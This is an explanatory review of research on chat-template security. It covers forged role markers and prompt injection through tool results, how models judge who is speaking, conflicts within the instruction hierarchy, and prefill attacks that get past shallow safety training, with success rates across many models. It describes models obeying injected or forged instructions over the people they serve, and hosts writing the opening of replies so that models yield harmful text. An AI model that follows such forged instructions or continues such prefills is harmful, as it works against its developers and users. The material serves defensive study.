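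Zhan and colleagues tested whether the vector alone explains a forged marker's effect. They kept the token sequence the same and replaced only the reserved markers' vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of direct-harm cases with the original vectors. Using the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces lowered the rate to 58.4%, while using the vector of the ordinary token closest to the reserved one gave 98.4%. The effect therefore comes from a single learned vector, and neither the marker's text nor its id number is necessary.

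The vector doesn't have to belong to the correct marker either. With the vector of an unrelated reserved token, the attack still succeeded in 96.1% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 86.9% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.1% for the original on Qwen3-8B. Neither of the ordinary vectors fully restored the attack on Qwen3-8B, but they fell short by only 6 to 7 points because the gap on that model is small.

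Changing the role in the forged message from system to user moved the gap by less than 3 points for these two models. The reserved tokens seem to matter mainly because they mark the start of a new message, whatever its role. For GLM-4.5, however, the gap was 25 points smaller with a forged user message than with a forged system message, because its user marker worked fairly well even as ordinary tokens.

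To find out where the preference comes from, Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with the chat models trained from them. Base models don't reliably end their turn, so the researchers compared logits instead of complete replies. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They subtracted the logit for the user's tool from the logit for the attacker's tool and compared this difference under Matched and Split. A gap of 0.68 between the two conditions, for example, means that the reserved ids roughly double the odds in favour of the attacker's tool.

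| Model | Gap before instruction tuning (logits) | Gap after instruction tuning (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

None of the base models had a clear preference for the reserved marker, but instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions in chat format, moved all three models towards it. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because reserved markers appear during this training only where a real message begins or ends. Their vectors therefore become a signal that new instructions may follow, and a forged marker with the same vector produces the same signal.

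### What token splitting can block

An honest host can keep this signal out of text from outsiders. The option Hugging Face describes does this by splitting reserved tokens into ordinary ones, but it is off by default and covers only tokens that the tokenizer's settings declare "special". Model developers often leave that label off the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. Those tokens then keep their reserved ids even with the option on, including in tool results, where an agent reads web pages and other outside text.

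Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their technical requirements. Many share a tokenizer, so there were 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the 400 models, the option left intact at least one tool-channel or reasoning token that an outsider could insert. Forged blocks made only from such tool-channel tokens had identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models tested. These blocks were weaker than forged system messages, but the option had no effect on them.

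Yang and colleagues found similar results in their sample, where 56.6% of tokenizers could still produce a reserved id from typed text with the option on. The figure was 84.7% for Qwen tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The teacher who runs gpt-oss-20b at home could rely on the option to split every marker that a pupil types, but a tutoring company using Qwen3 would need a more thorough safeguard.

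Both groups propose a similar remedy. The host encodes the template and the outside text separately, and for the outside text it uses a copy of the tokenizer that cannot recognise reserved tokens. The text reaches the model unchanged, but no marker typed in it can become a reserved id. This has little effect on ordinary content. Zhan and colleagues checked 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo, and their encoder changed no tokens.

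Software can also delete anything that looks like a marker, but this damages legitimate text. If a pupil asked the tutoring app to explain a chat template, the model might never receive the markers in the question. Yang and colleagues tested this with 200 tasks about text containing markers, such as copying it or naming the first marker. The five models averaged 2.2% correct when software deleted the markers and 59.9% with separate encoding. With the default tokenizer, they averaged 8.5%, partly because a model copying a marker may output the reserved token that ends its reply.

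Separate encoding removes the reserved id, but the text still looks like a marker. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, an instruction inserted in a user message succeeded 62.4% of the time without a marker, 92.8% with a forged user marker in ordinary tokens and 99.9% with one in reserved tokens. The reserved ids added only 7.1 points, far less than they did on most of the models Zhan and colleagues tested.

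The two results are easier to reconcile when the model has a reason to ignore the inserted text. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain instruction then succeeded in 4.1% of cases, while a forged marker succeeded in 98.3% with reserved ids and 50.0% with ordinary tokens. This 48-point difference is close to what Zhan and colleagues measured on the same model with the inserted text in a tool result. In the basic test, Llama-3.1-8B followed the forged instruction almost every time under both encodings, so the test could not show a difference between them. The added sentence did not help every model, since gpt-oss-20b still followed the plain instruction in 99% of cases.

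Splitting can also make attacks more successful. When Yang and colleagues removed the reserved ids, the average success rate of forged system messages in the basic test rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. They suggest this happens because the forged text then stays inside the user's current message, which the model is about to answer.

An outsider who can try many different spellings can also recover much of the attack's lost success. Zhan and colleagues searched over 100 alternatives for each model, none of which contained a reserved id. In direct-harm cases, the best alternative came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack. On three of the four models, it used ordinary tokens with vectors close to the reserved token's, which fits the result of the vector test on Llama. Edelman and colleagues found that six closed models also followed requests placed after typed markers, at 63.1% to 103.6%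 of the rate for real user requests.

### When the host is the forger

All of these defences control which tokens an outsider's text becomes. The cloud company that hosts the tutoring app could use them to stop pupils from forging developer messages and still insert a forged one itself, with the correct reserved tokens, because it writes the token ids after any splitting. Yang and colleagues state that a caller who supplies ids directly is outside the scope of any defence in the tokenizer.

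Zhan and colleagues tested only text that an outsider could place in a tool result. None of their experiments involved a host forging a developer's message, so extending their findings to hosts is an inference based on the host's control of the token sequence. The researchers did need a host's powers to run the experiments, because they sent token ids straight to the serving software and, in the vector test, replaced the model's input vectors, neither of which an outsider could do by typing.

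A host can put a forged developer message exactly where a genuine one would be. The model then receives the same sequence as it would for a genuine message, so it follows the forged instruction exactly as often as it would follow a real one. An outsider's forged marker appears in the middle of a tool result, where the genuine markers around it still give the true source. The success rates measured for outsiders' forgeries therefore do not show how often a host's would succeed.

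A model developer could train a model to disregard role markers made of ordinary tokens. This would help honest hosts when pupils or web pages include forged markers in their text, but it would not hinder a host that forges markers itself, because that host's markers are not made of ordinary tokens.

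## How models judge who is speaking

Correct role markers only help if the model uses them. To identify the speaker, a model should use the role name after the latest reserved token that opens a message. Experiments show that models also use writing style, position and ordinary text that looks like a marker. When these cues conflict with the real markers, a model may treat text as coming from the wrong role, which researchers call role confusion.

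### Why training need not teach the simple rule

Training rewards a model for predicting the right reply, whichever cue it uses. In the tutoring app, the company's rule has a developer marker, comes near the start and reads like a policy, while the pupil's message has a user marker, comes later and reads like a child's question. A model could use any one of marker, position or style to tell them apart correctly every time.

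Edelman and colleagues made this argument exact with a two-layer network that they designed by hand. The network has to work out whether the message before a reply came from the user or from a tool. It gives every position *j* in the text a score and takes the role from the position with the highest one:

score(*j*) = *κj* + *β*(*n*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ + *ηf*ⱼ)

Here *n*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the role name "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The value of *s*ⱼ is close to 1 if a reserved opening token comes just before position *j*, and *f*ⱼ is close to 1 if a typed imitation of one does. The constant *κ* favours later positions, *β* sets the weight of the markers, and *η*, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts.

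With *η* = 0 the network follows the correct rule, and with *η* = 1 it treats imitations the same as real markers. But if the training conversations contain no imitations, *f*ⱼ is 0 everywhere and the network gives the same output for every *η*, so training cannot favour *η* = 0.

With other settings, the same network ignores the markers and infers the role from the words in the message. The table shows when each rule identifies the sender correctly. The entries for the content rule are only probable, because a message can resemble another role's by chance.

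| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Typed markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Read the role after any marker, real or typed | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Read the role after a reserved token only | right | right | right | right |

The construction shows only that such networks can exist, but trained models also pick up shortcuts of this kind. In *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained models to distinguish a trusted system role from an untrusted user role. The models partly learned to recognise the type of task and how close a text was to the beginning of the input. Extra training data could correct each shortcut, but the researchers expected others to replace it. They got better results by changing the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens to make the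 two roles easier to tell apart.

### Role probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a token from the numbers a model computes for it. To train probes to identify a token's role, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and put each passage inside the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the difference that the markers made. Real conversations would make it hard to separate the effect of the markers from that of the writing style, because user messages have user markers and also sound like users.

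For a token with internal state *h*, the probe estimates the probability of role *r* as

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σ_q exp(*w*_q · *h* + *b*_q)

Each role has its own *w* and *b*, set by training the probe, and the sum runs over all the roles. The token's reasoning score ("CoTness" in the paper) is the probability of the reasoning role, and the other roles have similar scores.

Ye and colleagues then ran a conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. With no markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%. The probe had learned from markers alone, but in this test it responded almost entirely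 to style.

One conversation is little evidence, but a test on 200 real conversations gave similar results. The researchers put the user messages first inside user markers, then inside tool markers, as if an agent had read them on a web page.

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
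| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score dropped by only 3 to 12 points inside tool markers. It would have dropped to about 0% if the markers decided the role. The models' own answers kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% there.

These results show that style and markers move the internal state in similar directions. The model could still have information about the markers in a form that this probe does not detect. The probe's scores must also add up to 100%, so it assigns every token to some role, even if the model's state is ambiguous.

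For the system role, position had the strongest effect. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message at token 100, with its correct marker. The message's system score was about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. This test covered only one model, and gpt-oss normally receives its system message first, so a late one is unfamiliar.

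### From role confusion to behaviour

To test whether the scores predict a model's behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages that contained a hidden instruction to send out a private file. They kept the instruction the same but used 212 versions of the text around it, some of which attributed the instruction to the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

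The researchers fitted a logistic regression that also included the claimed role, because versions that claim to come from the user might be better attacks for some other reason. The user score still had a coefficient of 6.01, so among versions that claim the same role, a user score 10 points higher goes with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601). Forged reasoning had a comparable effect. Across six OpenAI models, harmful requests succeeded about 60% of the time with added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, and almost never without it.

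Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a weaker link between role confusion and successful attacks in two other models. They adapted the probes to measure how much a prompt with an injected instruction looked like a system message to the model, and compared 2,000 such prompts with 1,000 harmless ones. They reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen injected prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma-4-26B, it was 0.80 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task identified successful attacks better, with AUROCs of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma, so role confusion is probably only part of the explanation.

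All of this evidence is correlational. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) changed the internal state directly. They used "role" in a slightly different sense, to mean whether a user's message presents a command as something to do or as text to summarise. Their probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92 on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when command and text swapped their usual formatting between training and testing.

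The researchers then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools. In each pair, they replaced the part of one prompt's internal state that lies along the direction separating the two roles with the same part from the other prompt. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of the choices. A role signal can therefore be readable in a layer where changing it does not affect the model's action. Ye and colleagues report scores from the middle layers by default, so their scores may predict an action without measuring its direct cause.

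### Content against structure

In their "who said what" test, Edelman and colleagues show a model a finished conversation and ask it directly whether the message containing a few given words came from a tool. They compare the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

To test whether content can mislead a model about who is speaking, the researchers pasted several real messages into one without the markers between them, so a passage that sounds like the user may be inside a tool result. To test structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, and added typed markers that falsely suggest a new message. Misleading content hardly ever caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the model failed with typed markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with typed markers. The comparison is rough, because the results changed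 with the wording of the question and the researchers used whichever style of typed marker worked best on each model.

To see how training could produce such differences, they trained small networks on artificial conversations in which each role favoured different words. Most of the early training text had no role markers, and a tenth had markers made of ordinary tokens. The networks then trained on conversations that marked roles with reserved tokens. In the last phase, some messages contained another role's typical words, but the correct reply still depended on the true role.

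Misleading content alone fooled the networks only before the last phase, and typed markers alone fooled them only after it. The two cues together fooled them both before and after. After the last phase, the networks relied on any marker, real or typed, instead of content.

The team then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on the "who said what" test, one on misleading content and the other on typed markers. The table shows accuracy on kinds of examples that neither copy was trained on.

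| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on typed markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Typed markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Typed markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy became perfect at what it had practised but learned little or nothing about the other cue. By the same logic, a tutoring model that has learned to ignore pupils who write like developers might still accept a developer marker typed by a pupil.

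### What the injection-to-control ratio measures

The figures of 63% to 104% that Edelman and colleagues report for closed models compare two rates. In the control, a user asks for an ordinary task and, once the model has finished, for a second, often suspicious task from the AgentDojo benchmark. In the injection, the user asks only for the ordinary task, and a tool result contains the second request, with typed markers that make it look like a new user message. Each figure is the share of second tasks the model carries out under injection, divided by the share in the control.

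| Model | Ratio | Tool result asks | User asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A ratio of 104% for Claude Opus 5 means that the model carried out forged requests about as often as real ones. The excess over 100% is within the margin of error. The attack worked only 29.7% of the time, but models refuse many of these tasks even when a user asks, and dividing by the control rate corrects for that.

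The ratio measures behaviour, so it can't prove what source the model thought the text came from. A model that recognised the text as a tool result and obeyed it anyway would have the same ratio. The ratio also depends on how the software formats tool results. In the table, the injected text reached the model with its characters unchanged. With AgentDojo's default format, the attack's ratio was 86.6% on GPT-5.4, but the attack did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. With a different format, which also altered line breaks and quotation marks in the injected text, the ratio was about 83% for both models.

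### Position, role and label

Even a model that identifies the sender correctly has to choose which instruction to follow. A system message usually comes first, has a system marker and reads like a policy, so any of these could be the reason a model ignores it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied them separately in 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions, such as how to capitalise the field names in a file. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and moved it between positions, between chat roles, and between a real role and a plain-text label.

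The experiment tested 14 open-weight models, with reasoning on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,887,356 replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases. When each line had its own message, the rate fell to between 23% and 63%. The wording and order of the two lines stayed the same, so the real boundary between messages affected what the models did.

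The researchers also tested a line from the application's operator, which they put in the system message for Qwen models and the developer message for gpt-oss. The ranges in the table cover all the models in each family.

| Family | Later line wins, between user, tool and saved-note messages | Operator's line wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
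| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 models mostly follow the latest instruction, even when it contradicts the system message. With such a model, a pupil's later message could override the tutoring company's rule even if the rule had the correct marker. When the gpt-oss models act, they usually follow the developer's instruction, which fits the ranking OpenAI trained into them. But their different chat format could also explain this, and there are only two of them. Counting all usable replies, including those where the model takes no action, gpt-oss-20b follows the developer's instruction in 35% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 51%.

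To separate the role from the label, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's line first in a user message, with a plain-text label naming its source. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, models followed this copy more often than the line in the genuine system or developer message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The role marker may not be the cause, because the templates also put the tool descriptions in that message. In formatting tasks, which offered no such tools, the genuine message was not at a disadvantage in any configuration, and the gpt-oss models followed the genuine developer message 11 to 14 points more often than the labelled copy.

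Other work suggests that a model can detect a conflict and still follow the lower-ranked instruction. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) measured how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed to the first token of Llama-3.1-8B's reply. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of prompts when they came from the system and the user, and in 16% when the text attributed them to a majority and a minority of people. Yet the system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%.

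*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, although its internal state contained a readable signal about how to resolve them. Of the eight models tested, some treated the system role as a sign of authority, some were barely sensitive to it, and some followed the system message less often than their behaviour without separate roles would predict.

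Ye and colleagues attribute failures of the instruction hierarchy to models misidentifying roles. In gpt-oss-20b, the ratio of system score to user score predicted whether a user's instruction would override the system's, with an AUROC of 0.74. This supports their explanation for this model but doesn't rule out other causes. Weak obedience seems to be another cause in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

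Ye and colleagues conclude that style is the main influence on how a model perceives roles. Zhan and colleagues found that the reserved token accounts for most of a forged marker's effect in three of four model families. Edelman and colleagues found that the mix of cues varies between models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team changed and measured.

Ye and colleagues put different markers around text that had a strong style. Zhan and colleagues kept the injected words the same and changed only how the markers reached the model, so the gap they found does not measure how much a change of style would have added. The same marker can have a large or small effect depending on the other cues. For illustration, suppose that a model adds its cues into a total *z* and accepts a text as the user's with probability 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and that a user marker adds 2 to the total.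 The marker then raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8% if the style contributes 4, but from 27% to 73% if the style contributes −1.

This can explain only part of the difference. In three of the four models that Ye and colleagues compared, the user score started at 84% to 88%. That left some room for an effect, but tool markers lowered the score by only 3 to 9 points.

The rest may come from measuring a role score in one case and an action in the other. The probes measure which role the model represents text as belonging to, and they leave out the marker tokens. Zhan and colleagues counted tool calls, and on two models the attack worked about as well when the vector of an unrelated reserved token replaced the marker's own. The model may therefore use a reserved token mainly to detect that a new message has begun, and use style to judge whose it is. Both findings could then be true of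 the same model. The effect of message boundaries in Laddha and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

Ye and colleagues' probe experiments and Zhan and colleagues' tests also have only one model family in common, Qwen3. The two teams largely agree there, because on Qwen3-8B the text of a forged marker has more effect than its reserved tokens. Ye and colleagues did not probe Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS, where the reserved token matters most, so it would be premature to conclude that style dominates in those families too. Edelman and colleagues' results for closed models can't settle the question, because outsiders can't insert reserved tokens into those models for comparison. Their results do show that typed markers can be enough when the surrounding text also imitates a real conversation.

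A direct test would be to run one model on Zhan and colleagues' pairs of prompts, which have identical text but different token ids, and record both its role scores and its tool calls. If reserved tokens changed the tool calls but hardly changed the role scores, that would support the explanation based on message boundaries.

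## Prefilled assistant turns

The instruction hierarchy ranks the assistant's own messages below the developer's, so they should not override the tutoring company's rule. But a host can write the beginning of the model's reply and leave the model to continue a sentence that already breaks the rule.

In a prefill, the host fixes the first tokens *ŷ* of the reply to an input *x*, and the model continues from them. If *y* is the rest of the reply, the model would have written the whole reply by itself with probability

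*p*(*ŷ*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *ŷ*)

A prefill removes the factor *p*(*ŷ* | *x*), the model's own probability of starting its reply with *ŷ*. The host can supply any opening equally easily, even one that the model would generate once in a million replies.

### Kinds of prefill

| Kind | What the host writes | In the tutoring app |
|---|---|---|
| Opened reply | the first words of the current reply, with no closing marker | "The answer is" |
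| Fabricated earlier turn | a complete assistant message earlier in the conversation | an earlier reply that gives 17 × 23 = 391 outright |
| Prefilled reasoning | some or all of the reasoning before the reply | "The pupil only needs the result", in the analysis channel |

With the invented markers from the first section, an opened reply ends like this:

`OPEN user BODY What is 17 × 24? CLOSE OPEN assistant BODY The answer is`

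If the host adds CLOSE and another user message, the same words become a fabricated earlier turn. The model then begins a new message, so the fabricated turn is part of *x* in the formula above. That turn can still affect the reply, because the conversation contains an example of the model giving answers away.

### Ordinary uses

Most prefilling is harmless. The `continue_final_message` setting in Hugging Face's library removes the tokens that end the last message so that the model continues it. In the library's example, a user asks for JSON, a common format for structured data, and the assistant's turn already contains an opening brace and the field "name". The model is then most likely to continue with a value for that field, not a polite introduction. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to fix a format and to keep the model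 in character during role-play. Some providers have since stopped accepting prefills.

A host can also use the setting to finish a reply that reached its length limit, by putting the cut-off text back into the assistant's turn and letting the model continue. The prefill is then the model's own words, and the model receives the same sequence as if it had never stopped.

One of the library's standard functions treats any final assistant message as a prefill by default. With a reasoning model, prefilling the answer also closes the reasoning block, so the model can't reason further before continuing the answer. To have the model continue prefilled reasoning instead, the programmer has to name the reasoning field in the prefill setting.

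### The tutoring example in numbers

Suppose the tutoring model nearly always begins with a hint. The table shows invented probabilities for its replies to "What is 17 × 24?"

| Opening | Probability of this opening | Probability that the reply then gives 408 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint | 97% | 1% | 0.97% |
| "The answer is" | 0.2% | 95% | 0.19% |
| Anything else | 2.8% | 10% | 0.28% |
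| All replies | 100% | | 1.44% |

Without a prefill, the pupil gets the answer in about 1.4% of replies. If the host starts the reply with "The answer is", only the second row applies, and the pupil gets it in 95%. The weights, the developer message and the question are the same in both cases.

If the developer trains the model to use that opening ten times less often and to give hints instead, the ordinary rate falls from 1.44% to 1.27%, but the prefilled rate stays at 95%. To lower the prefilled rate, training has to change what the model writes after the opening, for example by making it continue with "something you can work out yourself. What is 17 × 20?"

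### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that ordinary safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

The researchers then tested such phrases on the base model, which had no safety training. Without a prefill, it produced harmful text for 68.6% of the requests. When they prefilled a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore become much safer just by learning to begin its responses to harmful requests with a refusal.

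To see whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with the base model along the text of harmful answers. They measured the difference at position *t* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D*ₜ = Σᵥ *p*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) · log [ *p*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) / *p*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer before position *t*. *D*ₜ is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, *D*ₜ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. As this pattern predicts, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when prefilled with 5 tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0% when prefilled with 40.

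Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people who write training examples hardly ever write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. The second is that in reinforcement learning, developers score the model on its own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for them to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason from the mathematics of training. Training changes the weights most where the model predicts the target text badly. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes the weights little. The proof assumes that, after some position, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − *ε*. The gradient of its predictions, which measures how much a small change in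 the weights would alter them, is then below *C*√(2*ε*), where *C* is a constant. With *ε* = 0.01, the limit is about 0.14 *C*.

Real text is less predictable than that. Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended language. At *ε* = 0.5 the limit is just *C*, so the theorem guarantees very little there. It makes the general tendency plausible but can't show how strong it is in a real model.

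### Later tests of the account

Recent words in a reply can outweigh an earlier refusal. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it produced harmful text more than 75% of the time. A developer who protects only the first part of the reply therefore leaves the rest exposed.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined the internal states of four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A probe used each model's state at the end of the request to estimate whether the request was harmful. It gave equally high scores to requests that the model refused without a prefill and to those it complied with after one. The prefill comes after the request, so it can't change these scores. After a prefill, the models complied even though their internal states had encoded the request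 as harmful.

Kwon then tried to bring the refusals back in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the internal signal for harmfulness to different parts of the reply.

| Where Kwon added the signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

This supports Qi and colleagues' emphasis on the start of the reply, but the important part is several tokens long. In a related test, random signals of the same size restored 14% of refusals, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way.

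Another of Kwon's experiments suggests why a prefill works. In a base model without safety training, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from drawing on the prefill. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while an equally large interruption elsewhere left it at 64%. This model had not been trained to refuse, so the prefill seems to work mainly as the beginning of any text does, by making a matching continuation likely. The same would apply to "The answer is" in the tutoring app, where the rule is unrelated to harm.

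Refusal also seems to weaken gradually. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked internal refusal and harmfulness signals in Llama-3.1-8B through 572 prefilled replies, measuring each in standard deviations above its average for harmless requests. When the attack succeeded, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 to 0.72 during the prefill, while the harmfulness signal fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. When the attack failed, the refusal signal started higher, at 2.16, and ended at 1.66. These figures show only a correlation, but they fit Kwon's finding that recognition of harm persists after the prefill.

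How far into a reply the protection extends depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely unsafe tokens were in a trained model than in an untrained one. It reports an average difference in log probability of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100 with its comparison method and 9.0 with its own. Even the comparison method had some effect that far into the reply, so the protection is concentrated in the first few tokens but not limited to them.

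### How often prefills succeed

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefilling so far, on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 kinds of prefill with five variants each, for 115 attempts per request. Two other models graded the replies without seeing the prefill. An attempt counted as successful only if both graders rated the reply harmful and any helpfulness score was at least 0.8 out of 1.

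The results for six large models depend on how many kinds of prefill the host can try.

| Model | Best single kind | Any of the 23 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | close to 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | close to 100% |

Both columns allow repeated attempts. A single kind succeeds on a request if any of its five variants does, and the researchers picked the best kind for each model after seeing the results. The last column counts a request if any of the 115 attempts works. If every attempt had the same independent chance *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

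1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% for 5 attempts and 90.2% for 115. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, but a high figure in the last column can still come from a low success rate per attempt. That column is relevant to a persistent host, who can try again very easily.

For a fair comparison, Struppek and colleagues also sent every request 115 times without a prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably, but DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. Repeated attempts alone therefore account for much of DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect score with prefills, whereas prefilling accounts for far more of the score on Kimi-K2-Thinking.

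Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, prefill attacks succeeded at similar rates across model sizes, and in one group of Qwen3 reasoning models the larger ones were more vulnerable.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models vary more, partly because of where the prefill goes. In most of them, Struppek and colleagues placed it at the start of the reasoning. The harmful text then usually appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The team counted these cases as successes, which makes sense for a host, which can read every token, but overstates how much harmful text users would see in an app that hides the reasoning.

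gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills in its analysis channel, where even the full set of attempts succeeded on only 25% of requests. In the final channel, the figure was at least 99% for both gpt-oss models. Skipping the reasoning made gpt-oss-120b less capable, however. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 points with almost every kind of prefill. A prefill designed for this model avoided most of the loss, costing 4.8 points and succeeding on 92.2% of harmful requests. Tailoring also raised the rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32% to 55%, so resistance to general prefills says little about a host that studies one model.

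All these figures come from automated graders, and Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful information was correct. Most requests asked for general information, so the rates may differ for technical questions that need careful reasoning.

Models released since then are still vulnerable. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested two closed models and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from April 2026. They sent 100 harmful requests through the companies' own services, with and without a prefilled start to the reply.

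| Model | No prefill | Same opening for every request | Opening written for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | about 1% | 78% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Prefilled reasoning alone had almost no effect on any of the three. Combined with a prefilled opening to the reply, it raised the success rate to as much as 99% for the most vulnerable models. This fits the shallow account, because after prefilled reasoning the model still generates the first words of its answer, where its safety training is strongest.

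The result seems to contradict Struppek and colleagues, who obtained harmful text from prefilled reasoning alone, but the two studies examined different outputs. Brůna and colleagues supplied finished reasoning that ended with a sentence meant to stop the model from adding more, and they examined the answer. Struppek and colleagues let the model continue the reasoning and counted what it wrote there.

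DeepSeek V4 Flash graded all the replies, including its own. One of the researchers regraded 100 of them by hand and gave the same grade to 92, so the large differences between models are probably real. Brůna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 may resist because it notices altered text, although *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models do little better than chance at this without a cue.

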